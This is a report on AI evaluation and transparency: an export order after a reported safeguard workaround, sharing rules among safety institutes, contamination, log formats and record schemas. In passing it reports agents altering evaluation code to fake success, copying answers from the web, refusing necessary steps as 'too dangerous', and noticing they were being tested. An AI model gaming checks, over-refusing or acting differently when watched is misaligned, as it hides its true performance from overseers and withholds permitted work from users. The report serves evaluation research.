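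Mayer Brown doubted that these powers extended that far. Commerce had never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Congress was still considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the order applied equally to Canadians and Russians. The firm accepted that the fear of foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Because Commerce withdrew the order so quickly, a court may never decide whether it was lawful.

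The order followed a test result that few people could check. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive told the government. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence. It had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known flaws, and it said that other public models could find them without any workaround. Before the launch, testers from the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of requests.

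These findings don't conflict, because a model can resist every universal jailbreak and still have a narrow weakness. People disagreed about how much the weakness mattered. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had read the research, thought it did not justify the order, while President Trump's adviser David Sacks thought Anthropic was playing down a serious problem. CAISSI and UK AISI could have helped settle this if each had received a written description of the attack and tried it on Fable 5 and its rivals. Some reports gave another motive for the order, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026) noted in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that these reports rested on a single source and that Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with the company.

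### Whether foreign institutes lost access

By Anthropic's account, the order made no exception for allied governments, so it covered UK AISI's British staff. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) quotes Narayan as saying that the models were "cut off for everyone in Britain". British officials asked the White House for an exemption but had got little by 15 June. TechSpot wrote, without giving a source, that UK AISI had lost access to models it was evaluating. Chatham House reported that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and withdrew it days later because of the order.

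UK AISI therefore very likely lost access to both models, though it doesn't seem to have confirmed this. The interruption to its work on Mythos 5 lasted six weeks at most, because it was running the model again by 25 July, when the accident in its cyber tests began. The order came too late to affect the tests before launch, but an institute trying to reproduce those tests in the second half of June would have had no model to run, unless it was one of the American bodies whose access to Mythos 5 Lutnick restored on 26 June.

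Foreign governments have to plan for this to happen again, as the reported American request in September to test new models first suggests. In July a Singaporean member of parliament asked his government whether the country needed continued access to the best models and, if not, how far behind would be acceptable. Singapore's digital ministry replied that access was helpful for specific uses such as advanced research (MDDI, 2026).

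### What the Canadian institute advises

Institutes also hold back material that no law obliges them to keep secret. In July 2026 the Canadian AI Safety Institute published advice on where to draw the line, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, as part of a series by members of the Network. Its starting point is that evaluators should be as open as they can. They should report:

- what the test is for and which uses of the model the result applies to;
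- the method, including what they measured, why it was the right thing to measure, and what the test data contain;
- the version of the model and its settings, such as temperature and prompts;
- the uncertainty and limits of the result, normally with confidence intervals;
- any relationship with the developer that might bias the result.

The institute says, for example, that if another AI model marked the answers, evaluators should give its version and prompt and explain how far humans checked its marks. They should also mention questions whose answers change over time, such as who the Canadian prime minister is. The amount of detail should depend on the risk the tested model poses.

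The institute distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand a result without learning how to misuse the model. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent oversight organisations, can get more under suitable controls. Developers may need the full findings, including weaknesses, so that they can fix them. Evaluators should think about withholding three kinds of material:

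| Material | Reason to withhold it | What evaluators can still share |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous datasets, such as questions and answers about making weapons | They could teach someone to cause harm | How they built and checked the data, with a general description and perhaps synthetic examples; the data themselves only to vetted recipients with a legitimate need |
| Adversarial findings, such as working jailbreaks | They could show the public how to attack a model | A broad description for the public; the method itself for the developer and for bodies such as the Network's members |
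| Items that might enter a model's training data | Models could learn the answers, which would spoil the test | Part of the set, with the rest kept for future tests |

Following the first part of the advice would fill some gaps in UK AISI's spring posts on Mythos. The advice on trusted bodies is harder to apply, because the institute does not say who should do the vetting or what happens when two governments trust different people. The advice is also not binding, and the institute warns that overly rigid standards could encourage gaming.

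### Contamination and held-out test sets

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, so a test published online with its answers may end up in the training data. This is called contamination, and the model may then answer from memory. For example, if a model can solve half the questions it hasn't seen, but 100 of a test's 500 questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right, it scores 60% instead of 50%. Evaluators can't tell from the score alone that contamination raised it.

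Some test authors put a canary string, a long, unique piece of random text, in every file. Model developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model can complete the string, it was probably trained on the files. But filtering depends on developers doing the search, and it fails if someone copies the questions to another site without the string.

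A held-out test set is a better check. Test developers split the items at random, publish one part and keep the other secret. If they publish 250 of the 500 items and all 100 contaminated items are in the published half, the model scores 70% on that half and 50% on the secret half. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance. If they keep only 25 items secret, the score on those items has a margin of error of about 20 points, and the comparison is nearly useless.

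ISED gives another reason to withhold a large share of test items. Developers can use published items to generate similar ones and train on those, so a model may do well on that style of question without having seen the secret ones. Evaluators have not yet settled how much to withhold. The Canadian institute thinks that impartial bodies, including the Network's members, are well placed to hold the secret items and run the tests.

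As with DualChem, this secrecy protects the test but prevents others from reproducing the results, and giving a second team the items adds to the risk even if its staff are careful. An institute that tests a closed model on the developer's servers has to send the questions there. Anthropic, for instance, keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to look for misuse, though an institute's agreement might have different terms. If ten institutes each ran the same secret test on models from five developers, each developer would receive the questions ten times. An institute can avoid sending out the questions by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

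### Thurnherr's proposal for the Network

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), which came out before the Canadian advice, Lara Thurnherr of King's College London proposed rules for what the British and American institutes should share with the rest of the Network. She saw three benefits in sharing. Common standards would spare companies conflicting demands and make it harder for them to move to the most lenient country. Openness would build trust between governments, and more institutes could work on the same problems without duplicating each other's work.

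She worried mainly that information would leak and that companies would stop cooperating. To weigh these risks against the benefits of sharing, she asked whether the information contains company secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build a more capable model or threaten national security. In her view, the institutes should share the information if both answers are no, keep it from the Network for now if either is yes, and decide case by case if the answer is unclear.

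| Category | Information | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Lessons from running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, test software such as Inspect, definitions of AI incidents | Low risk, and useful to every member |
| "Gray Area" | Early research, risk forecasts, detailed test methods, results shared after a model's launch | Methods could help someone bring out a dangerous ability, and results could annoy the developer |
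| "High Trust" | Results shared before launch, access to unreleased models, proprietary information about models, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Leaks could help rivals or thieves, and companies might stop cooperating |

She said the institutes might still share "High Trust" information with particular allies, and the joint British and American tests of 2024 fit that description.

Her categories conflict with the Canadian institute's advice on adversarial methods, which would let evaluators send a working jailbreak securely to the Network's members. Thurnherr would decide case by case. The risk of leaks, which worries her, grows with the number of recipients. If each institute had a 2% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4% with two institutes and 18% with ten. But an institute that doesn't know about a jailbreak can't check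 whether it works on the models its own country uses. It makes sense to share a method narrowly until the developer has fixed the weakness, and widely after that.

The proposal also treats Britain and America as equals with better information than everyone else. She thought this advantage might not last, and within about a year an American order had cut Britain off along with everyone else.

Thurnherr argued that researchers should divide her categories more finely, and item-by-item marks are a good candidate for a separate category. A list showing only which numbered questions a released model got right contains no question text and would help an attacker very little. Judged by her two questions, most such lists could be shared by default unless the developer objected, although she places test results as a whole in the "Gray Area".

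### Checking a test without seeing the items

Suppose the Canadian institute has 300 secret multiple-choice questions about producing a toxin, and a model gets 60% of them right. Japan's institute wants to know whether to trust that figure, but the Canadian institute won't share the questions.

Japan could send a staff member to Ottawa to read the questions, check the answer key for mistakes and run the test again. Some British agreements mention staff exchanges, but there seems to be no public account of a visitor re-running another institute's secret test. The visitor would need a clearance for any classified items, which could take months, and in the United States the deemed-export rule could also apply. A government can bar foreigners overnight, as the June order showed. After the visit, colleagues at home would have to rely on the visitor's account of the findings, and the visitor would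 still have the dangerous knowledge.

Canada could instead run the test at its own site on Japan's behalf. Japan would send its harness, or an open-weight model, and Canadian staff would run it on an isolated computer and return only the scores. Institutes have already run tests for one another, as Singapore did in the 2025 exercise, but the other members could see the tasks. Institutes are still developing ways to do this with hidden items, for example in the American centre's work with OpenMined.

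As with OpenMined's software, Canada would have to inspect the program first, and Japan would have to trust Canada to run it properly. Japan could partly check this by sending the same model twice under different names, since the two scores should differ only by chance. It could also send a program that always answers "A". If each question has four options and the correct answers are spread evenly, that program should score about 25%, give or take five points. Neither check would reveal a wrong answer key.

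The least intrusive option is for Canada to describe the test and write some synthetic examples. Evaluators already publish descriptions, as UK AISI did for The Last Ones and Scale AI for DualChem. The idea of adding synthetic examples comes from the Canadian advice. But Canada would choose the examples, which might be better than the real questions, and a description can't show whether the marking is right. A very detailed description could also reveal which steps in making the toxin matter most.

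Japan could use the examples to write 300 questions of its own and attempt a replication. If the model then scored 45% instead of 60%, Japan's questions might be harder. To find out, both institutes could run the same several open-weight models on their own questions and compare the scores. If those models did about equally well on both sets, the difficulty would probably be similar, and the 15-point gap would need another explanation.

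An institute can also make a secret test easier to check later by publishing a cryptographic hash (a digital fingerprint) of the whole file before using it. Once the test is retired and its questions are released, anyone can confirm that the institute did not change them after seeing the results. This works for questions that are secret only to keep them out of training data. Questions about making a toxin would still be dangerous after the test was retired, so outsiders might never be able to check them.

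## What an evaluation record contains

An institute that keeps its questions secret can still tell others how it ran the test. The most detailed source is the log of the run. An evaluation record describes the result much more briefly, listing who tested which model, with what settings, and how they scored it. To compare records by computer, institutes also need a schema, an agreed list of fields with a type and a meaning for each. If one institute writes "helpful-only model" and another writes "safeguards: off", they may mean the same thing, but a program won't match them.

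### The Inspect log

Inspect, UK AISI's open-source harness, writes a log for every test. The Network's members used Inspect in their joint exercises and CAISI used it to test Chinese models, so its log is the closest thing the institutes have to a common format. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists the log's fields. Each log has a header that describes the whole run.

| Part of the header | What it stores |
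|---|---|
| Test | Name, version and source file, with any options the tester chose |
| Items | Name and location of the dataset, the items' IDs, and whether the harness shuffled them |
| Model | Name and settings, and any other models with a role, such as a grader |
| Limits | Maximum tokens, messages, time and cost per item; number of attempts at each item |
| Code | Git commit and package versions |
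| Results | The value of each metric, and how many items finished without an error |
| Running | Start and end times, tokens used, and any changes to the settings during the run |

A commit identifies one saved version of the code. Inspect also records whether the code had unsaved changes, because the commit alone would then not be enough to rebuild the test. The list of package versions could have saved Batzner and colleagues some work on the reordered rows in Entity-Matching, if it included pandas.

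An entry for each attempt at each item follows the header. It holds the question, the correct answer, the whole conversation, the final output and the score, and for an agent, the sequence of tool calls and other events. One field gives the limit that ended the attempt, if there was one, so a reader can tell a wrong answer from an attempt that ran out of tokens. Another shows whether a different model answered in place of the one under test.

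Logs can grow to several gigabytes, but a program can read just the header or a summary with one short entry per attempt, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. The header is fairly safe to share, although it may contain prompts. The summary includes the questions and correct answers, so an institute with secret test questions would have to remove both before sharing its scores.

Matching scores from two institutes also takes some care. If the items have no IDs of their own, Inspect numbers them in order, and those numbers become unreliable once someone shuffles the items. Inspect gives each attempt a unique identifier, but a second run of the same question gets a new one.

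Testers sometimes have to correct a score after the run, for example because the grader had a bug. Inspect keeps the original score beside the new one, with the name of the person who changed it and space for a reason. This works well for honest corrections but does not protect against fraud, since the log can be a plain text file that anyone can edit.

The most useful feature for reproduction is a command that extracts a run's configuration from its log. A second command starts a new run from the extracted file, so another team doesn't have to work out the settings from a written description. That team still needs the test's code, the items and access to the model. Re-running a test from a log executes code that the log names, so UK AISI advises people to do this only with logs they trust. Reading a log does not run that code.

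The header of an Inspect log has no dedicated field for the organisation that ran the test, its relationship with the model's developer, or the state of the safeguards. Staff can add these as free-form notes, but two institutes would probably word them differently. Inspect's developers designed the log for the people running the test, who already know these things.

### What a score leaves out

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of UK AISI, the American centre and several other organisations, explains how to check a result by studying its logs. In its running example, agents had ten attempts at each of the 40 Cybench puzzles, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and scored lower than expected.

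The logs showed part of the reason. In some attempts the agent refused to take a necessary step, often calling it "too dangerous", or stopped halfway. The scoring counted these as failures, just like attempts in which the agent tried everything and could not find the answer.

Suppose an agent solves 80 of 400 attempts and refuses in 100 others. Its score is 20%, but it solved 27% of the attempts it didn't refuse. The 27% is closer to what an attacker could get from the model after breaking its safeguards. It may still be too high or too low, because the agent may have refused mostly on the hard puzzles or mostly on the easy ones. Readers can't see this problem if a report gives only the 20%.

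Dubois and colleagues first looked for refusals by searching for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This caught a few cases but missed others, because models refuse in many different ways, and they concluded that they needed a more sophisticated scanner. Another AI model can do the scanning, but it makes mistakes too, so people have to check a sample of its decisions.

Dubois and colleagues also recommend choosing deliberately which logs to read. Good candidates include logs of successful attempts with suspiciously few steps, attempts that hit a limit, and models that solve hard puzzles but fail easy ones. Problems can go unnoticed for a long time if nobody reads the logs. In AgentHarm, a test of harmful agent behaviour, researchers discovered only later that error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested.

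Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected other cases in which logs changed the meaning of a score:

| Effect on the score | What the logs showed |
|---|---|
| Too high | Agents found the answers to hacking puzzles in online blogs |
| Too high | Agents changed the evaluation code so that it reported success |
| Too low | A scoring bug in the HCAST test suite understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16% |
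| Too low | Agents lacked tools they needed, and adding them often raised performance by more than 10% |
| Correct but incomplete | Agents refunded or charged customers more than double the right amount |

They also studied logs from τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent deals with simulated airline customers. Because of errors and ambiguities in the tasks, a strict measure that requires success on all five attempts had understated the agents' performance by nearly 50%.

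Kirgis and colleagues argue that better tests, with no leaked answers or broken tools, would not be enough, because designers can't foresee every shortcut and more capable agents will probably find more of them. The cheating that UK AISI found in its cyber tests supports this argument. Even in a well-made test, some facts never affect the score. For example, a model that considers deceiving the evaluator and then answers honestly gets the same score as one that never considers it.

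An institute that must keep its logs secret can still publish what its staff found in them. It could state how many logs they read, how many refusals they found, and how they scored the refusals.

### The guidance from NIST and the Network

NIST AI 800-2, the American centre's guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models, covers how to run and report a test and includes a reporting template. It still seems to be a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the "initial public draft" until 31 March 2026, and the Network was still linking to that draft in July. The guidance's practices are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes, so even a final version would not oblige anyone to use the template.

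The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on the draft in its own guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which members completed in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls it the Network's first best practice guidance.

The Network asks evaluators to keep full logs and enough information for someone else to interpret them. Most of what it asks for would have prevented or revealed a problem that researchers have already encountered.

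| What evaluators should keep | A problem it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Task logs, which trace the tested model's work | Refusals scored as failures |
| Judge logs, which trace the work of a model that marks the answers | A judge that accepts harmful help because it comes with a warning |
| Model version | Two checkpoints with the same name |
| Provider | A hosting company that runs the model at lower precision |
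| Code commit | Two versions of a test with different scoring |
| Settings, prompt templates and scoring rules | A token limit that cuts off replies |
| State of the safeguards, with a reason for the choice | A comparison of a protected model with an unprotected one |
| Purpose of each run | A debugging run that someone mistakes for the final test |
| Configurations tried and discarded, with reasons | A tester who tried many set-ups and reported the most convenient |

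The last row is the most demanding and the hardest for outsiders to check. Li and colleagues found that the choice of set-up can change a score a lot, so a reader needs to know how many set-ups came before the published one. An evaluator could delete the failed attempts without leaving a trace. Preregistration helps only a little if, like UK AISI's, it leaves out the final prompts and settings.

The Network says that scoring should always be the same for the models being compared, but that prompts can differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. A record of such a comparison needs to include the prompt used for each model.

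The Network suggests dividing the items into separate groups so that evaluators don't tune a model on the questions that produce its final score. Two to five items are for a first look, 70 to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the reported result. For Cybench, that would leave 8 to 12 puzzles for the result. With 12 puzzles and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 28 percentage points. The Network says the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of items matters more. For a small benchmark, tuning on a different benchmark would be better.

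The guidance covers only tests in which software or another model marks the answers, and mainly tests of what a model can do. It leaves out agent tests, safeguard tests, expert assessments, tests of how a model tends to behave, and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps the person using it. It therefore doesn't cover most of the institutes' best-known results, including The Last Ones, Zero Energy, the attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards and the study of non-experts writing virus protocols.

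The Network says that many of its practices also apply to agents, and refers readers to other documents for the rest. Recording the commit and token limit is as useful for The Last Ones as for a multiple-choice exam. But an agent's record would also need to describe the simulated network, its faults and its rules on internet access. UK AISI says Network members plan to turn to agents next.

### The Every Eval Ever schema

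Batzner and colleagues designed Every Eval Ever as a common format for results from different harnesses, which neither the Network's guidance nor the Inspect log provides. It stores one record for each run in JSON, a structured text format, and accepts results from a harness, a leaderboard or a published paper. Each record has five blocks.

| Block | What it stores |
|---|---|
| Source | Who produced the result, and whether it came from a run or from a document |
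| Model | Developer and name, and the hosted service or software that ran the model |
| Configuration | Temperature, number of samples and similar settings |
| Results | Each score, with its scale and uncertainty |
| Item-level data | A link to an optional file with prompts, replies, correct answers and marks |

The source block classifies the evaluator's relationship to the model as "first party" (the developer), "third party" (an independent body) or "self" (the people who submitted the record). *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) also lists "collaborative", which would suit a test that an institute ran jointly with a developer. An institute that tests an unreleased model would normally be a third party, but that label does not record its dependence on the developer for access.

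The results block records whether a higher or lower score is better, since a score of 0.31 would be good on a measure of toxic language but poor on a coding test. The block can also hold standard errors and confidence intervals. The test and the creation of the record have separate dates, so a score copied from an old paper won't look new.

The separate file of item-level data can hold simple answers, conversations, or an agent's messages and tool calls. Keeping it apart from the main record would let an institute publish the scores and send the file only to partners.

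When a setting is unknown, the contributor leaves the field out and the record notes that it is missing. This prevents a program from filling in a default, such as a temperature of 0. Contributors often leave many fields empty, which the schema allows because its designers wanted to include existing results with poor documentation. The schema doesn't seem to have a separate mark for a value that the evaluator knows but is keeping secret, so an institute would have to explain that in the field for additional details.

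Nobody can change a record once the project has accepted it. If a record contains a mistake, the project issues a correction or a retraction, and the original remains available to anyone who has already used it. The repository can also keep conflicting results. For example, it holds both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores, with records showing that the scores came from different harnesses.

Every run also gets its own random identifier, even if another record appears to describe the same test, which avoids discarding a real second run. But one result could then enter the repository twice, once from a paper and once from a leaderboard, and a careless reader could mistake the pair for a successful reproduction. The project's checker warns contributors about duplicates, though Batzner and colleagues leave removing them to whoever analyses the data.

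Few people would retype their results to fit a new schema, so the project supplies converters for Inspect, HELM and lm-evaluation-harness, and contributors have written others. A converter reads a log and writes the matching record, along with the item-level file if the log has the data. It can't add information missing from the log, so an institute that converted an Inspect log would still have to add its own name and its relationship with the developer.

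The project then checks that each record has the required fields and values of the right type. The check would catch a temperature written as a word, but not a temperature of 0.7 that should have been 0.

### Evaluation Cards

Researchers can analyse thousands of such records, but a minister's adviser deciding whether to trust one score needs something simpler. Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards on top of the Every Eval Ever records. The system adds descriptions of each benchmark and facts about each model, such as its release date. It also works out which names refer to the same thing, since sources may call one model "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4".

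The system gives every score a path with five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a composite index if there is one, the benchmark, a part of the benchmark, and the measure. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH is recorded as its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by the firm Artificial Analysis. Two scores labeled "MATH" that have different paths are not directly comparable.

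Evaluation Cards then show four signals:

- **Reproducibility** warns of missing settings, such as the temperature, the prompt template or the limit on reply length.
- **Completeness** shows how much of the expected documentation exists.
- **Provenance** shows whether the developer or someone else reported the score.
- **Comparability** points out differences in set-up, and scores that diverge between reporters.

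The first of these can mislead when the questions are secret. An institute could fill in every setting and avoid the warning, even though no outsider could run the test. So the signal is better at detecting a poor record than at confirming a good one. Reuel and colleagues also left out choices that evaluators make before a run, such as pilot tests, because published sources rarely mention them. They expect other documents, such as preregistrations, to cover these choices.

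### One result written as a record

Suppose Institute A tests an unreleased model, Model X, on the 200 multiple-choice computer security questions from the earlier example. It runs the test five times and gets 63%, 64%, 65%, 66% and 67%, an average of 65%. The table shows the complete record and the version that Institute A publishes when the model launches.

| Field | Complete record | Published record |
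|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Institute A, a third party; the developer supplied access | Same |
| Purpose | Final test | Same |
| Set-ups tried | Three prompts, on 40 separate questions; staff kept the one with the fewest badly formatted replies | Same |
| Model | Model X, checkpoint x-1102, on the developer's servers | Model X, with Institute A's own label X-1; checkpoint name **withheld** (developer's confidence) |
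| Safeguards | Off | Same |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7; limit of 4,000 tokens per reply | Same |
| Prompt | Full text | Same |
| Code | Inspect version, commit and package list | Same |
| Questions | 200 questions with answers, version 1.2 | Description and hash of the file; text **withheld** until Institute A retires the test (risk of contamination) |
| Scoring | Compares the chosen letter with the answer key; a cut-off reply counts as wrong | Same |
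| Result | 65%; the five separate scores; 95% interval 59% to 71% | Same |
| Comparison | A named open-weight model, with the same set-up: 52% | Same |
| Marks | 1,000 marks, each with a fingerprint of the question | Same |
| Log review | Staff read 50 replies and scanned the rest; 4 cut off, no refusals | Same |
| Logs | All 1,000 conversations | **Withheld** (they contain the questions and the developer's hidden instructions) |

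The interval is calculated by treating the 200 questions as a sample from a larger set of possible questions, so it is much wider than the spread of the five runs, which have a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The standard deviation is the figure to use when somebody repeats the test on the same questions.

Suppose the developer lets Institute B have the complete record, the questions and access to the model. Institute B exports the configuration from A's log, runs the test five times and averages 58%. If its runs vary as much as A's, chance alone should produce a gap of more than about 2.3 points only one time in twenty, so the seven-point gap between the two institutes' results needs an explanation.

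Institute B matches the questions by fingerprint, compares the marks with the paired test, and finds that almost the whole gap comes from 14 questions that the model answered correctly for A and wrongly for B. In B's logs, the model refused to answer any of the 14. According to the record, A tested the model with its safeguards off, so B asks the developer which version it received and learns that the safeguards were on. Neither institute's test was faulty, and B now knows that the safeguards block about 7% of the questions.

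Institute B can't run the same test from the published record alone. It can check that the 1,000 marks average 65%, recalculate the interval, and see how often the model's answers to a repeated question received the same mark. It can't find a wrong entry in the answer key or read the four replies that Institute A's harness cut off.

Institute B could write 200 questions of its own, try a replication, and use the comparison model to check whether its questions were much harder than A's. Even if the two sets were equally hard on average, the choice of questions alone could produce a gap of up to about 8.5 points, so B could conclude very little from a score of 58%.

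If Institute B buys access to Model X after its launch, it can at least learn from the published record that Institute A tested with the safeguards off. The label X-1 also helps, because Institute A can call the next checkpoint X-2 without revealing the developer's internal name for either.

Writing "withheld" with a reason is also better than leaving a blank, because Institute B then knows that the value exists and can ask the developer for the checkpoint name or Institute A for the questions. In line with the Canadian guidance, A could prepare another version, including the questions, for trusted partners. If the existence of a field were secret, as it might be with a classified test, A would have to leave that field out.

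Institute A can fill some of the gaps once it retires the test and releases the questions. If A follows the rule in Every Eval Ever, it will issue a new record that refers to the old one and leave the old one unchanged, so that readers can see what the institute knew and published at each date.

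## How complete published records are, and whether one format can serve several countries

Every field in Institute A's record has either a value or a stated reason for being blank. Most published results come with far less information. Two surveys measured how much is missing in 2026, and both relied on the Every Eval Ever repository. Batzner and colleagues counted its contents on 4 May. Reuel and colleagues took results from it, added facts about the models and benchmarks, and made their own count on 4 June. The surveys share data and several authors, so they are not independent checks on each other.

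### What the surveys counted

In May the repository held about 230,000 results on 2,273 benchmarks and 22,235 models. The number of models is too high because some are listed more than once. For example, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" have separate entries, with 610 and 604 results. The results came in 31 formats because each harness or leaderboard uses its own.

Batzner and colleagues averaged their figures both across all results and across formats, counting each format equally. Suppose one format has 9,900 results, none with a temperature, and another has 100, all with a temperature. The first average is 1% and the second is 50%. The table uses the second method so that one large format doesn't determine the average.

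| Field | Average share of rows that have it, with each format counting equally |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the source or dataset | 96% |
| Identifier for the measure | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Hosting platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Limit on reply length | 23% |
| Model's licence | 3% |

The hosting platform is recorded much less often when every row counts equally, and is blank or "unknown" in over 98% of rows. About 71% of the rows come from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers, and papers report their settings in many different ways, if at all.

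Reuel and colleagues grouped 101,955 results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, and checked whether each had the minimum information needed for a re-run. For an ordinary test, that meant the temperature and the limit on reply length. For an agent, it also meant the harness, the plan the agent followed and its limits. At least one required item was missing from 96.5% of combinations, and none of the combinations that involved agents had the plan or the limits.

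For the median benchmark of 635, the records filled 10.7% of a 28-field list, the equivalent of three fields. The list covers things like a benchmark's purpose and known weaknesses.

### How to read the blanks

The 96.5% figure may be higher or lower than the share of results that cannot be reproduced. A result can pass the check and still not be reproducible, because the check ignores the hardware and the random seed. The check also flags some fields that are correctly left blank. For example, when lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of the listed answers on TruthfulQA, it generates no text and so has no temperature to report. Other missing values may be in an appendix that was never added to the repository.

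The 10.7% median depends heavily on how many benchmarks an automatic tool has covered. The tool writes descriptions of benchmarks from their papers and web pages, and it had covered only 211 of the 635. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with such a description scored 93% for completeness and the others 11%. If that pattern holds throughout, running the tool on another 107 benchmarks would give more than half of the 635 a description and raise the median from about 11% to about 93%, even if the benchmarks' authors wrote nothing new. The low median is therefore poor evidence that the authors documented their work badly.

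For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an independent party had reported a score. Although the developers knew the models best, their records included none of the basic test settings, while the independent records included 16.6% of them on average.

Of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had scores reported by only one party. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which they could compare scores from several organisations on the same measure, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. GPT-5's scores on the maths test MATH-500, for example, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

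Some of these gaps are probably not real disagreements. Chance can easily separate two scores by a few points on a 100-question test, but many popular benchmarks are much larger, so chance explains only part of the gaps. The software that decides which names refer to the same thing also makes mistakes, and was right 77.4% of the time in a sample of 200 benchmark names. The survey reports scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2 on the MMLU-Pro exam, but Llama 3.2 is a family of models of different sizes, so the two scores may belong to different models.

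### Where the institutes' reports are

None of the 27 sources that Batzner and colleagues list is a government institute, and those sources account for essentially all the rows in the repository. An institute's results could still have entered through a research paper, and would then appear under alphaXiv. Reuel and colleagues don't report separate figures for institutes either, but three of the twelve people they interviewed ran or led evaluations at government agencies. Reuel and colleagues also say they are in contact with CAISI and UK AISI.

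The surveys therefore can't show whether institutes document their tests better or worse than everyone else. UK AISI's April post on Mythos would fail the check for a re-run because it gives the token budget but no temperature. The 2025 joint hacking tests come much closer to passing, with a published temperature, token budget, harness and number of attempts. Two examples are too few to generalise from, but someone could apply the same check to every report the Network's members have published. There are so few that a small team could probably do it by hand in a few weeks.

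The surveys also cover only what people published. Inspect automatically saves the temperature and limits that a tester sets, so an institute that leaves them out of a report usually still has them. The institute can fix the omission much more easily than an academic who never recorded the settings.

### What a shared format would let institutes do

If all the institutes used one format, a program could compare results from London, Tokyo and Ottawa and show which settings differed. A record would have shown that the teams in the November 2024 exercise set different limits on the length of replies, which was one cause of Singapore's low first maths score. With complete records, readers could also see why the British institute's top score for the reference models rose between the two joint reports of late 2024.

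Shared records would also help institutes find errors that don't show up in a single result. If nine institutes get about 60% on a test with the same open-weight model and the tenth gets 45%, the tenth has a reason to check its harness. If they shared their marks for each item, two institutes could run the paired test, which needs far fewer questions to detect the same gap.

Reusing old runs would save money. Batzner and colleagues estimated what it would cost to repeat every evaluation in their repository. They assumed 1,000 questions per evaluation, 100 tokens in and 20 tokens out per question, and 60% more tokens for a model that marks the answers. With a mid-priced model at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens:

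cost per evaluation = 160,000 × $3/1,000,000 + 32,000 × $15/1,000,000 = $0.96

For 230,000 evaluations, that comes to about $221,000. The estimate is about $4,000 with a very cheap model and no marking, and $368,000 with an expensive model.

These figures leave out agent evaluations, which cost far more. UK AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would have cost about $2,000 at the typical price, about 2,000 times as much as the average evaluation in the calculation above. An institute that could rely on another's record for a comparison model would save the most on tests like this. But it could rely on the record only if it included the agent's limits and tools, and public records almost never do.

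There is little evidence that a shared format works across governments. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026) describes software for the EU's regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Each country can add its own tests, and the software stores all the results in one data model. The paper calls the benefits for comparison across Europe "prospective rather than demonstrated". *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a commentary published on the OECD's AI website, argues that companies working in several countries would save money if evaluations varied little from country to country. That is plausible, but the commentary does not estimate the saving.

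### Different legal ideas of a sound test

Countries disagree on what a good evaluation has to prove. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that some put more weight on what a model can do and others on who can access it or on human oversight, which makes it hard to write one template for all of them.

So far, few of these differences involve legal obligations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification across 16 of the 20 jurisdictions it studied. Only four binding provisions require anyone to carry out an evaluation. Two of these, Article 55(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, apply to the model's developer. In most places, developers assess themselves.

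The EU has gone further than most on how to test. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the developers who sign it to make their model evaluations reproducible. An earlier proposal by Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024), fellows at the research organisation RAND, listed reproducibility among four qualities that evaluations in the EU should have, along with internal validity (whether the test itself is sound), external validity (whether the result holds outside the test) and portability.

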